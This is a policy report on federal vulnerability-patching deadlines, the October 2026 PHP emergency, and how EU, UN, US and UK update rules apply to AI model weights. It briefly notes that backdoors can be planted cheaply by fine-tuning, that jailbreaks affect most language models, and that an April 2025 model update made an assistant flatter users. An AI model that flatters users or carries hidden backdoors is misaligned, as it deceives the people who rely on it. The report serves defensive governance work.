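Researchers can report model flaws elsewhere. MITRE, the non-profit that helps run the CVE system, started a scheme in 2024 for companies to share anonymised reports of attacks on AI. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, catalogues failures in models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard flaw report and a centre that would pass reports to every supplier affected. EU law also requires some manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities quickly. These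 schemes could alert an agency to a backdoor, but a report to any of them doesn't start a deadline under the CISA directive.

### Why CISA shortened the deadlines

Attackers have become much faster at exploiting new vulnerabilities. Mandiant, Google's security company, calculated that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. These averages cover only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026) puts the share of CVEs with publicly known exploitation at about 1%. The trend is therefore a better reason to patch a few vulnerabilities very quickly than to rush all of them.

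Most organisations patch far more slowly than that. A 2024 report on data breaches by the US telecommunications company Verizon found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the KEV vulnerabilities on their systems after patches became available. According to Tenable, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, Verizon's 2026 report found that the share of vulnerabilities organisations had fully fixed fell in 2025, from 38% the year before. Neither figure measures federal agencies alone, but a three-day deadline is a large change from common practice.

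CISA also cites AI, saying that attackers' use of it "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. A patch shows attackers which lines of code were faulty, and an AI model can help them turn that into a working attack. AI also helps defenders. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 that the organisers had not planted. Finding and fixing flaws faster means more patches for agencies to install, so agencies need a way to decide which can wait.

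AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports CISA's estimate that only 1% of agencies' vulnerabilities needed a patch within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The rest, up to 39%, had deadlines of 14 or 60 days. Agencies could use the extra time to test the less urgent patches, which reduces the conflict between speed and testing.

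The 1% figure may not hold if AI lets attackers automate attacks that used to need a skilled person, because the answer to the third question will then be yes more often. For an unlisted vulnerability that gives total control of a public server, changing that answer from no to yes cuts the deadline from 14 days to three. FedRAMP already tells cloud suppliers to assume that an attack is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't.

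### Can agencies comply?

Chris Butera, the CISA official who presented the directive, said agencies would be able to meet the three-day deadline despite recent cuts to their staff and budgets. He told reporters this was why CISA had not chosen 24 hours. The deadline therefore reflects what CISA thinks agencies can manage as well as how fast attackers move.

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also criticizes the guidance for not covering vulnerabilities that have no patch, or attacks that begin before CISA lists the vulnerability. The first criticism matters a great deal for AI models, whose flaws often have no patch. The second is only partly fair, because exposed systems have a three-day deadline for any vulnerability that lets attackers automate the attack and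 take total control, even when CISA hasn't listed it.

IANS Research says the deadlines are shorter than those of most well-run companies. Carpenter, whose company sells software with fewer known vulnerabilities, expects trouble in large organisations where a committee must approve each change. He also found few, if any, commercial scanning tools that could apply the four questions, and says the data on automation and control has not traditionally covered every CVE. CISA's view of agencies' systems also has gaps. IANS Research says that many agencies had blocked the addresses CISA scans from, and that the directive orders them to stop.

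AI systems can make patch deadlines harder to meet. An agency can often patch model-serving software in three days, but a new version may need a newer driver, and the agency has to check that the model still works with both. Staff also have to know where the software is running. A scanner may find vLLM on an official server but miss the copy that a research team installed to try out an open-weight model.

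### The PHP emergency of October 2026

A recent test of fast patching involved PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP's code reported two critical vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). Both could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. PHP isn't AI software, but agencies would face a similar need to patch quickly if a popular program for serving models had such a flaw.

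Details of the PHP flaws leaked on 20 October, before the developers were ready, and they released patches the next day (Deniz, 2026, *php2shell*). The NSA and FBI told organisations to update immediately or take their systems offline (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*). Amazon later found that somebody had tried to exploit PHP on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the patches (Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of hacking attempts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes*).

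For several days, nobody could confirm that any of the attempted attacks had succeeded. In *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, Constantin (2026) reports that the best public evidence came from decoy servers run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. On 24 October, attackers ran 35 commands on them. Karimi warned that the decoys' configuration made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere. CISA added both vulnerabilities to the KEV catalogue on 26 October and gave civilian agencies until 29 October to fix them.

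The directive's full table was not yet compulsory, but applying it to these dates shows how it would have worked. This example assumes that the deadlines run from the release of the patches and that the vulnerabilities give an attacker total control.

| System | Deadline before listing | Deadline after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Public server, if the attack is automatable | 24 October | 29 October at the latest, with a check for compromise |
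| Public server, if it is not | 4 November | 29 October, with a check for compromise |
| Internal server, if the attack is automatable | 20 December | 29 October, with a check for compromise |
| Internal server, if it is not | Next upgrade | 9 November |

If the attack counted as automatable, public servers would have been due for repair on the day of the first confirmed successful attack, five days before the deadline that CISA actually set. That favours the new directive over the 2021 one, which set deadlines only for listed vulnerabilities. But the result depends heavily on that classification. Attackers could certainly automate their attempts, but the directive's test is whether they can do so reliably, and almost all the early attempts failed. A cautious official would have classed the attack as automatable, while one who waited for proof would have given agencies until November.

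The listing came late by CISA's own standard. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, reports that CISA treats attempted exploitation as active exploitation, so Cloudflare's count on 22 October could have justified a listing four days earlier. The attempt on 17 October also shows why agencies need to check for compromise, since even an agency that patched within minutes of the release would have been exposed for at least four days.

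Whether the emergency deserved so much alarm is still in dispute. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether security experts overreacted. The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each reported successful attacks and then withdrew the claims. Another company, Dream, said attackers had used a chain of vulnerabilities to take over 25 servers, including some linked to the US government, but CISA named no victims in its listing. Deniz mentions that a researcher broke into an unpatched server in about 19 hours to win a prize, so the danger was real for at least some configurations.

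By 27 October, after six days, owners had patched just over 10 million of the 42 million PHP services that the company Censys could see on the internet, yet no wave of confirmed break-ins had followed. This suggests the attack was hard to carry out on ordinary servers, although quiet intrusions may come to light later. An agency deciding on 21 October knew none of this. Patching that week was sensible, but taking a working service offline was harder to justify unless the agency couldn't patch it.

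Some owners couldn't update because PHP's developers no longer supported version 8.1 or anything older, and offered only minimal fixes for three of the old versions. Greig quotes experts who fear that millions of sites run versions too old to update. CISA advised taking such systems offline, which is also the likely outcome for a badly flawed AI model that nobody can repair.

The directive also sets no deadline for suppliers to write a patch, only for agencies to install one. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of PHP maintainers had known about the bug for two years. This gap is wider for AI models, since a repair may take months to write and minutes to install.

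### Cloud suppliers, contractors and classified systems

Civilian agencies remain responsible for meeting the deadlines when a third party hosts their information. IANS Research says this includes cloud services with or without FedRAMP certification, and considers the requirement unusually onerous. An agency that uses a hosted model can't patch the serving software itself. If the supplier is slow, the agency can only complain, restrict what it sends to the model, or stop using it.

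FedRAMP puts some of the pressure on suppliers. It had planned to make its new vulnerability rules compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028, but changed the date to 7 December 2026 after CISA issued the directive. Suppliers that need more time can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan that all agencies will see. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

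The rules are more flexible than this threat suggests. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) says that suppliers "must" find and manage vulnerabilities in general, but only that they "should" fix KEV vulnerabilities by CISA's due dates. For other vulnerabilities, it sets targets according to the likely harm to agencies, whether an attacker could reach the flaw from the internet, and whether exploitation is likely. The target for the most harmful vulnerabilities is 12 hours in the strictest class of service and four days in a less strict class. The least urgent vulnerabilities in that less strict class have a target of 192 days. Each period starts from the supplier's own evaluation of the vulnerability.

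These FedRAMP rules fit AI models better than CISA's table does. They define vulnerabilities to include weaknesses of any kind, even an out-of-date security document, and not only CVEs. A supplier could therefore evaluate a backdoor in a hosted model and give it a target date. It could also meet the target by reducing the harm, for example with a filter rule, while it works on the model. Suppliers should also look for vulnerabilities in anything new or significantly changed, which could reasonably include a new set of weights. But the rules don't mention weights, and a supplier that rates a backdoor's likely harm as low gives itself months to deal with it.

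CISA can reach cloud suppliers faster in an emergency. In February 2026, FedRAMP passed on a CISA emergency order about Cisco networking products, and every certified supplier had to report back by 27 February, even if it used none of these products. CISA could use the same route to find out which suppliers host a flawed model.

Contractors have to follow the directive only if their contracts require it, and CISA has told agencies to review those contracts. Some contractors already face consequences for slow patching. In October 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported that the FBI had removed an Accenture contractor after a missed patch led to a breach.

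The directive doesn't cover national security systems, or certain other systems run by the Department of War and the intelligence agencies, because CISA has no authority over them. Butera encouraged everyone else to treat it as good practice. Executive Order 14409 does apply to national security systems but sets no patch deadlines for them. An agency could therefore have three days to patch the program behind a public benefits chatbot, while CISA sets no deadline for the same program on a classified intelligence network.

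## What do update laws for other products require, and do they reach AI models?

CISA's directive sets deadlines for agencies, but some laws for other products put duties on the supplier. Makers of routers, cars and pacemakers must plan for updates before they sell a product, and in some cases must keep issuing them for years afterwards. These laws cover much of the ordinary software in an AI system. They cover model weights less consistently, and the European ones mostly exclude systems built only for defence.

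### Connected products in the EU

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

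The Act requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and provide security updates free of charge, unless a business customer has agreed to other terms for a tailor-made product. Consumer products should normally install updates automatically, though users can postpone them or turn the feature off. Products on professional networks don't have to install updates automatically if an update could interfere with operations. That exception seems wise after the CrowdStrike outage, and a ministry's own network would normally qualify for it.

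Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also provide security updates separately from new features, so that customers can install a fix without other changes. This is easy enough for serving software but much harder for a model, because fine-tuning has side effects. A supplier might therefore deliver the fix only as part of its next model. It could reasonably argue that separating the fix isn't feasible, though it could still release a filter rule separately.

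The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Suppliers often replace AI models within a year or two, so they may claim that a model has a short expected life. That claim would be weak if the supplier knew that customers kept its models on closed networks for much longer.

A manufacturer can stop patching an old version once it has released a substantially modified one, but only if users can move to the new version without paying for it or for changes to their hardware or software. This condition could matter for models that customers run themselves. If a new model needs twice as much memory, the supplier may have to keep patching the old one.

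Each security update must stay available for at least 10 years. This helps closed networks that update rarely, but it also lets anyone planning a rollback attack get old files with valid signatures. The Act requires a secure way to distribute updates, and protection of programs, data and settings against changes the user hasn't authorised. It doesn't prescribe digital signatures or any particular defence against rollback attacks.

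### Reporting within 24 hours

Manufacturers now have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of either event and a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of it. The reports go through a single platform to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform the affected users.

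The European Union's example of a severe incident is an attacker getting malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses for security updates. The SolarWinds attack fits that description well. The hijacking of Microsoft's Agent Framework in November 2026 was similar, but it is less clear whether the reporting duty applied, because free open-source packages often fall outside the Act. According to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, organisations that support open-source projects will also have to use the platform, but only once their duties take effect.

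The rules for reporting vulnerabilities would cover few flaws in a model's learned behaviour. As with CISA's KEV catalogue, the duty to report depends on evidence that somebody has exploited the flaw, which is hard to get for a backdoor. If a researcher finds a backdoor in good faith before anyone has exploited it, the supplier doesn't have to report it. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so a supplier without one has no deadline. A filter rule would probably count as a mitigating measure and start the 14 days.

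### When a new version counts as a new product

Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. The manufacturer must then assess the product again, though it can reuse tests of the parts that haven't changed. An update that only reduces a security risk doesn't normally count as a substantial modification. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance the Commission adopted in July 2026, adds that an update can count if it significantly alters the product's cybersecurity risk.

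Letting an assistant run commands on a user's computer would presumably qualify, but replacing its weights with better ones for the same task might not, even if every number in the file changed. The test also doesn't cover ordinary performance, because the Act deals with security. A translation model that became worse at one dialect would need no new assessment.

Anyone other than the manufacturer who makes a substantial modification to a product and then supplies it commercially takes on the manufacturer's duties, at least for the part they changed. A contractor that fine-tunes a supplier's model and sells the result could therefore become responsible for fixing it.

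### Which models the Cyber Resilience Act covers

Coverage depends heavily on how the model reaches its users.

| How users get the model | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Through a website or network connection only | Usually not |
| Through an installed app that depends on the app maker's own hosted model | Yes, the app and the hosted part together |
| Through an installed app that depends on another company's independently developed hosted model | The app, but usually not the model |
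| Inside software they buy and install | Yes |
| As free open-source software that nobody makes money from | No, though organisations that support it for commercial use have lighter duties |
| Inside a paid product built on free open-source software | Yes, and the product's maker must also deal with vulnerabilities in the free part |

Two customers could thus send the same question to the same model on the same server, one through an app and one through a website, and only the app user would be using a covered product. A separate EU law on network security applies to many cloud providers, but it regulates how they manage risk and doesn't give customers a right to product updates. Orrick also reports that a manufacturer's internal build systems and update servers don't count as part of the product. The manufacturer must still distribute updates securely, but build systems, which attackers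 used in the SolarWinds case, are regulated less directly than the software they produce.

A publisher of open-weight models can't assume the Act's open-source rules apply. The Act defines free and open-source software by its openly shared source code and the freedom to use, change and redistribute it. Many open-weight models come with restrictions on use or without their training code. A repository such as Hugging Face doesn't become a distributor merely by hosting other people's software.

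A file of weights may not count as software under the Act, which defines software as computer code. A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) described computer code as machine code or source code. Both consist of instructions, whereas weights are numbers that the instructions use. Weights sold on their own might therefore fall outside the Act, while weights inside a program are part of a covered product, so the Act's protection of data applies to them. According to Orrick, the Commission may still issue guidance on how this law interacts with the AI Act.

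Products must reach the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities" if the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. Suppliers know that nearly every language model is open to some jailbreaks, so a strict reading could keep almost all of them out of installed products. Authorities are more likely to accept a supplier's argument that filters and limits on what the model can do have reduced the risk enough, but the protection would then depend heavily on the quality of the supplier's own risk assessment.

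### Cars and UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 sets rules for any software updates a carmaker chooses to make to its vehicles, but it doesn't require the carmaker to issue updates. It took effect in 2021, and the EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States isn't a party to the agreement behind it.

An authority first audits the carmaker's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It also approves each type of vehicle. For a later update, the procedure is roughly as follows:

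1. The carmaker records the old and new software versions, with data for checking their integrity.
2. It works out which vehicles should receive the update and confirms that the new software is compatible with what those vehicles contain.
3. It assesses whether the change affects anything the authority approved, such as braking, or any other function needed for safe driving.
4. If the change affects the approval, the carmaker asks the authority to extend it or grant a new one.
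5. The carmaker protects the update against tampering and tells the owner what it will change.
6. For an update sent over the air, the vehicle checks that it has enough power. If installation fails, the vehicle must restore the previous version or put itself into a safe state.

Uptane is one way to do the protective part, but the regulation leaves the technical design to the carmaker.

The regulation also introduced a version identifier called the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so a car might have an R79SWIN for the software relevant to its steering approval under Regulation 79. One identifier can cover software in several of the car's computers. It changes when an update requires an extended or new approval. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic socket. If the car doesn't store one, the inspector can check the software versions against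 a list from the manufacturer.

Suppose a carmaker retrains two models, one that understands spoken requests for music and one that keeps the car in its lane. The carmaker probably doesn't need to contact the authority about the first. The second may affect the steering approval, and if it does, the car gets a new identifier. This identifier is more useful than a file hash alone because it links the installed software to an approval. A similar identifier would be useful to an armed force with a fleet of drones.

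The procedure for failed updates also suits AI equipment that operates away from its network. But a failed installation is much easier to detect than a successful installation of a worse model. A retrained pedestrian detector could pass the same official track tests as the old one but miss some people the old one recognised. Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to have a process for validating its software, but doesn't specify how many road scenes to test, how many new failures are acceptable, or how long support must last. A companion regulation on vehicle cybersecurity requires carmakers to monitor threats and respond within a reasonable time, but sets no fixed deadline.

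### Medical devices in the United States

Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Since March 2023, manufacturers seeking permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell such a device have had to submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities, and a list of the device's software components. They must also make patches available, on a "reasonably justified regular cycle" for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.

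The law sets no deadline in days. Nonbinding FDA guidance from 2016 suggests that manufacturers tell customers about the more dangerous vulnerabilities within 30 days of learning of them and distribute a fix within 60. Section 524B doesn't cover devices already on sale in March 2023 until their manufacturers submit a new application. A hospital may therefore have two similar scanners, only one of which the manufacturer is legally required to patch.

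The more original part of US device law is the predetermined change control plan. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve a plan for certain changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application, provided it follows the plan. FDA guidance completed in December 2024 recommends three parts for AI devices:

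- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making them, including the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results a new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes could affect one another

A 2019 FDA discussion paper shows how this could work for an alarm in an intensive care unit. The software reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on hospital data to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies than before, and to correct weak performance in particular groups of patients. The plan describes how the manufacturer will collect and label the data and compare versions of the model.

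The figures below are invented, but the first and last retrained versions follow the FDA's two scenarios.

| Version | Emergencies detected | False alarms a day | Can the manufacturer release it under the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 95% | 10 | Already approved |
| Retrained version A | 96% | 6 | Yes, with updated information for users |
| Retrained version B | 93% | 4 | No, because it misses more emergencies |
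| Retrained version C | 95%, and it can predict them 15 minutes ahead | 6 | Not with the new claim, which needs another FDA review |

Version C may be the best of the three, but predicting an emergency is a different medical claim from detecting one. Doctors might act differently on a prediction, and the original plan included no tests for predictions.

This approach fits AI models better than anything in the Cyber Resilience Act, because it treats new weights as a normal event and sets the tests before anyone knows the results. A supplier can't relax the standard after a new version narrowly fails. OpenAI had no such standard for flattery in April 2025. The plan can also set a minimum for each group of patients, which helps catch failures that a better average would hide.

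But the alarm performs one task, and its success is fairly clear to measure. An intelligence assistant may translate, summarise and write code, and its supplier can't list every task in advance. A precise plan would cover only a small part of what the assistant does, and a plan for "general improvements" would be nearly useless as a safeguard. The tests would also miss a backdoor unless they happened to include its trigger. The method is more promising for a narrow model, such as one that recognises vehicles in drone footage.

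### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers hosted AI systems as well as installed ones. It puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, including some used in policing, border control and critical infrastructure. These must be accurate, robust and secure, and where appropriate must include measures against poisoned data and tampered models. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

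Under this Act, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, even if the same customer keeps using it. The high-risk requirements include accuracy and robustness, so an update that makes a model perform worse could count as a substantial modification even if it doesn't make the model less secure.

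The AI Act also lets providers plan changes in advance. When a system continues to learn after release, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out in the original assessment and documentation. For example, the maker of a face-matching system for border posts could describe its future learning, with minimum accuracy for different groups of travellers. The FDA reviews similar plans before manufacturers can use them, but the providers of most systems on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses assess their own compliance, so people outside the company might not see the plan until something goes wrong.

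These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The Parliament and the Council approved the change in June. The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Under the amended law, the new rules apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. This avoids forcing companies to rebuild everything at once, but it gives them a reason to leave old systems alone or to describe each update as minor. A provider might hesitate to replace a weak model if the replacement would bring the whole system under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which limits the problem for governments.

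Manufacturers of high-risk AI products that the Cyber Resilience Act also covers can use one set of evidence for both that Act and the AI Act. A product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its declaration of conformity shows the necessary level of protection. It must still meet the AI Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness. The European Union expects the manufacturer's risk assessment to consider poisoned data and inputs designed to fool the model, so its cybersecurity rules do cover model weights in these cases.

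Providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind most assistants, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documents up to date, with exceptions for some open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and protect them against theft or tampering. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a provider's later training of a model as part of the same model's life, so these duties continue through updates. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is a poor measure of danger because planting a backdoor by fine-tuning takes very little computing power.

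The Act's closest equivalent to a patching duty for learned behaviour is a narrow ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A system not intended for this is also banned if such results are foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union lists cleaner training data, refusal training and filters among the possible safeguards, and expects providers to take reasonable corrective measures when people get around them. What is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the model, including whether it is open source. Lawmakers have thus accepted that a supplier can have a duty to keep correcting what a model does, even when there is no CVE or faulty line of code, and that it can do less about copies it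 no longer controls.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but its advice on updates is more specific to AI than anything in the product laws. It uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to follow the code and "should" for recommendations. Developers shall provide security updates and patches "where possible", and operators shall pass them on to users. Where an update isn't possible, as with model flaws that have no patch, developers shall have other ways to reduce the risk.

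Under the code, a developer should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat its security testing. The code doesn't define "major", so a supplier could classify a new system prompt or a small round of fine-tuning as minor. The code also recommends giving operators early access to new versions and a way to choose between them, so they can test a change before relying on it.

Several other provisions answer problems that real incidents or experiments have exposed:

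- Operators shall tell users before they update a model. OpenAI didn't announce its April 2025 update in advance.
- Developers should keep a log of changes to system prompts, which could help to trace a change like the one to Grok.
- Developers shall publish hashes of the model components they release, so that others can check them.
- Developers shall record where public training data came from, and should include the web address and the date they collected it. If someone reports a poisoned page, they can then check whether they used it.
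- Operators should be able to restore a version known to be good.

A published hash protects less well than a signature, because an attacker who controls the model's page may be able to replace the hash too. The code's security tests wouldn't necessarily detect a decline in ordinary performance, although the code also recommends monitoring a system over time for changes that could affect security.

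The government wrote the code partly as a basis for an international standard. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned it into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, which keeps the code's 13 principles. The standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It is mainly useful to a defence ministry as ready-made contract language, since the ministry can make its provisions binding in a purchase contract without waiting for new legislation. The code has no general exclusion for defence.

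### The rules compared

The defence exclusions are narrow. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence, and those specifically designed to process classified information. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The supplier of a commercial assistant that a European ministry buys for office work can therefore still have duties under both laws. A version made only for a classified network would probably fall outside them, though the European Union encourages governments to protect such products at least as well.

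Neither law governs purchases by the US Department of War. American agencies might still benefit when a supplier sells the same software in Europe and the United States, because the supplier would have little reason to withhold a patch it had already written for Europe. For specially built systems, update duties would have to come from defence procurement rules and contracts.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | UN Regulation 156 | US medical device rules | EU AI Act | UK code and ETSI standard |
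|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Mainly manufacturers; also importers and distributors | Vehicle manufacturers | Manufacturers applying to the FDA | Mainly providers of AI systems and general-purpose models | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it |
| Update duty | Free security updates | None to issue updates; rules for those issued | Make patches available | Correct or withdraw systems that break the rules | Provide patches where possible |
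| Deadline | "Without delay"; first report within 24 hours | None fixed | Regular cycle; as soon as possible if critical | Immediate correction; high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| Integrity check | Secure distribution and protection against unauthorised changes | Protection of updates and version identifiers | Processes to keep the device secure; no set method | Protection against tampering for high-risk systems and the most powerful models | Published hashes |
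| Retesting trigger | Change to intended purpose or security compliance | Change that affects the vehicle's approval | Significant change outside an approved plan | Unplanned change to compliance or intended purpose | Any "major" update |
| Support period | At least five years, or expected life if shorter | None | None fixed | None fixed | None |
| Model weights | Inside covered products; unclear if sold alone | If part of vehicle software | If part of the device | Yes, including hosted models | Yes |
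| Defence exclusion | Products exclusively for defence or national security, or designed for classified information | Approval is optional in the EU for vehicles built for armed forces | None specific to defence in section 524B | Systems exclusively for military, defence or national security use | None |

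## What could a mandate for AI systems require, and what are the objections?

No US law in force in December 2026 sets out everything a supplier or agency must do when an AI system changes. Most of the requirements appear separately in patch directives, purchasing clauses, foreign product laws and bills before Congress. A mandate could combine nine duties.

In the table, "in force" means that a rule already binds someone, though not always an AI supplier. "Inference" means that the duty reasonably extends existing rules or responds to known failures, but no rule or proposal described so far applies it to AI systems in this form. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many federal agencies buy from.

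| Duty | Origin | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of versions, and where each runs | In force for agencies' software in general; House proposal for AI models; inference for prompts and filters | Pick a running system, hash its files and compare them with the inventory |
| Signed updates, with protection against old versions | Signatures are NSA advice; EU law requires secure distribution from December 2027; rollback protection is inference | Offer the system an altered file and an old signed one; it should refuse both |
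| Notice of changes to hosted models | In force in contracts with GSA's AI clause | Ask the same questions regularly and look for unannounced shifts |
| Retesting triggers | In force for US autonomous weapons and medical devices; inference for general assistants | Match the hash in the test report with the installed file |
| Deadlines by risk | In force for known vulnerabilities in civilian agencies; inference for learned behaviour | Compare the dates of discovery, repair and installation |
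| Tested rollback | NSA advice; regular drills are inference | Order an unannounced drill and time it |
| Support period | EU law from December 2027; inference for US defence systems | Ask for a trial patch to the oldest supported version |
| Vulnerability reporting | In force in the EU for exploited vulnerabilities; House and Senate proposals for the Pentagon | Compare the supplier's internal records with its reports |
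| Emergency path | GSA's clause lets the government suspend a model; a fast route for repairs is inference | Review every use of the path soon afterwards |

Most of these checks require few resources. Checking for unannounced changes is the hardest, because an inspector would have to ask the AI system each question many times to tell a real change from random variation in its answers.

A mandate should match the amount of retesting to the type of change. If every change required a full test, an agency would have to retest its assistant whenever a clerk added a document. A workable rule might require the full set of tests for new weights, a shorter set for a new adapter, prompt or filter, and only a signature and a log entry for a new document. A plan agreed in advance, like those the FDA approves for medical devices, could settle borderline cases.

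A support period would be a big change for suppliers of hosted models. Zava (2026) writes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring one version of its Sonnet model on 30 November. An agency with the right to repair the model itself could do without a long support period, but companies are very reluctant to grant such rights. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), opposes proposals that would presume the government has broad rights in everything a contractor delivers.

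### The clause that already covers model changes

GSA's clause comes closest to a US mandate on new versions of a model. It took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers purchases of large language models, chatbots, agents and similar products that handle government data. It presumably would not cover a model that only recognises vehicles in drone footage.

Before replacing or retiring a model, the contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to give the government access to the successor while the old model is still running. The overlap is at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The government may also run its own automated tests on the version of the system its staff use, which is better than testing a separate demonstration copy.

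The contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model perform worse, increases bias or weakens its safeguards. As Zava points out, those seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so agency staff may use the worse version before the agency hears about it. OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering update of April 2025 within seven days.

The duties are also weaker when the contractor resells somebody else's model. If the model's maker decides to retire it, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make its best efforts to provide access to the successor. Many agencies buy AI through resellers, so this exception could apply often.

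The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A supplier therefore couldn't avoid these duties by citing a standard term that lets it change its product at any time. Contractors must also report material violations of the clause within 72 hours.

### Four legal routes

| Route | Whom it reaches | Who can enforce it | Main gap |
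|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Suppliers, and subcontractors that handle government data | Contracting officers, who can suspend use or end the contract | Publishers of open-weight models who have no contract |
| Binding directive | Civilian agencies | CISA, mostly by requiring reports | Suppliers, except through FedRAMP or their contracts |
| Statute | Anyone Congress names | The agency Congress chooses, and the courts | Can take years to pass and apply |
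| Licensing | Any developer that wants to release a covered model | The licensing authority, which can refuse | Changes that operators make later, such as new prompts |

Contracts are the quickest route for national security systems, because the government doesn't need a new law to refuse to buy a system. GSA issued its clause as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its own purchasing regulations before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. The penalties are limited, however. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor is liable for the cost of shutting the system down only up to 25% of the order's value.

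CISA's directives don't apply to classified networks, but a 2022 presidential memorandum gave the NSA a similar power over national security systems. The two agencies could therefore issue matching directives for AI updates without waiting for Congress.

Licensing would reach the most developers but has the weakest legal basis. Executive Order 14409 disclaims it, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without a supporting statute. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system because courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. A duty to sign updates raises far fewer free-speech problems than a power to forbid publication.

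### Who supports which duties

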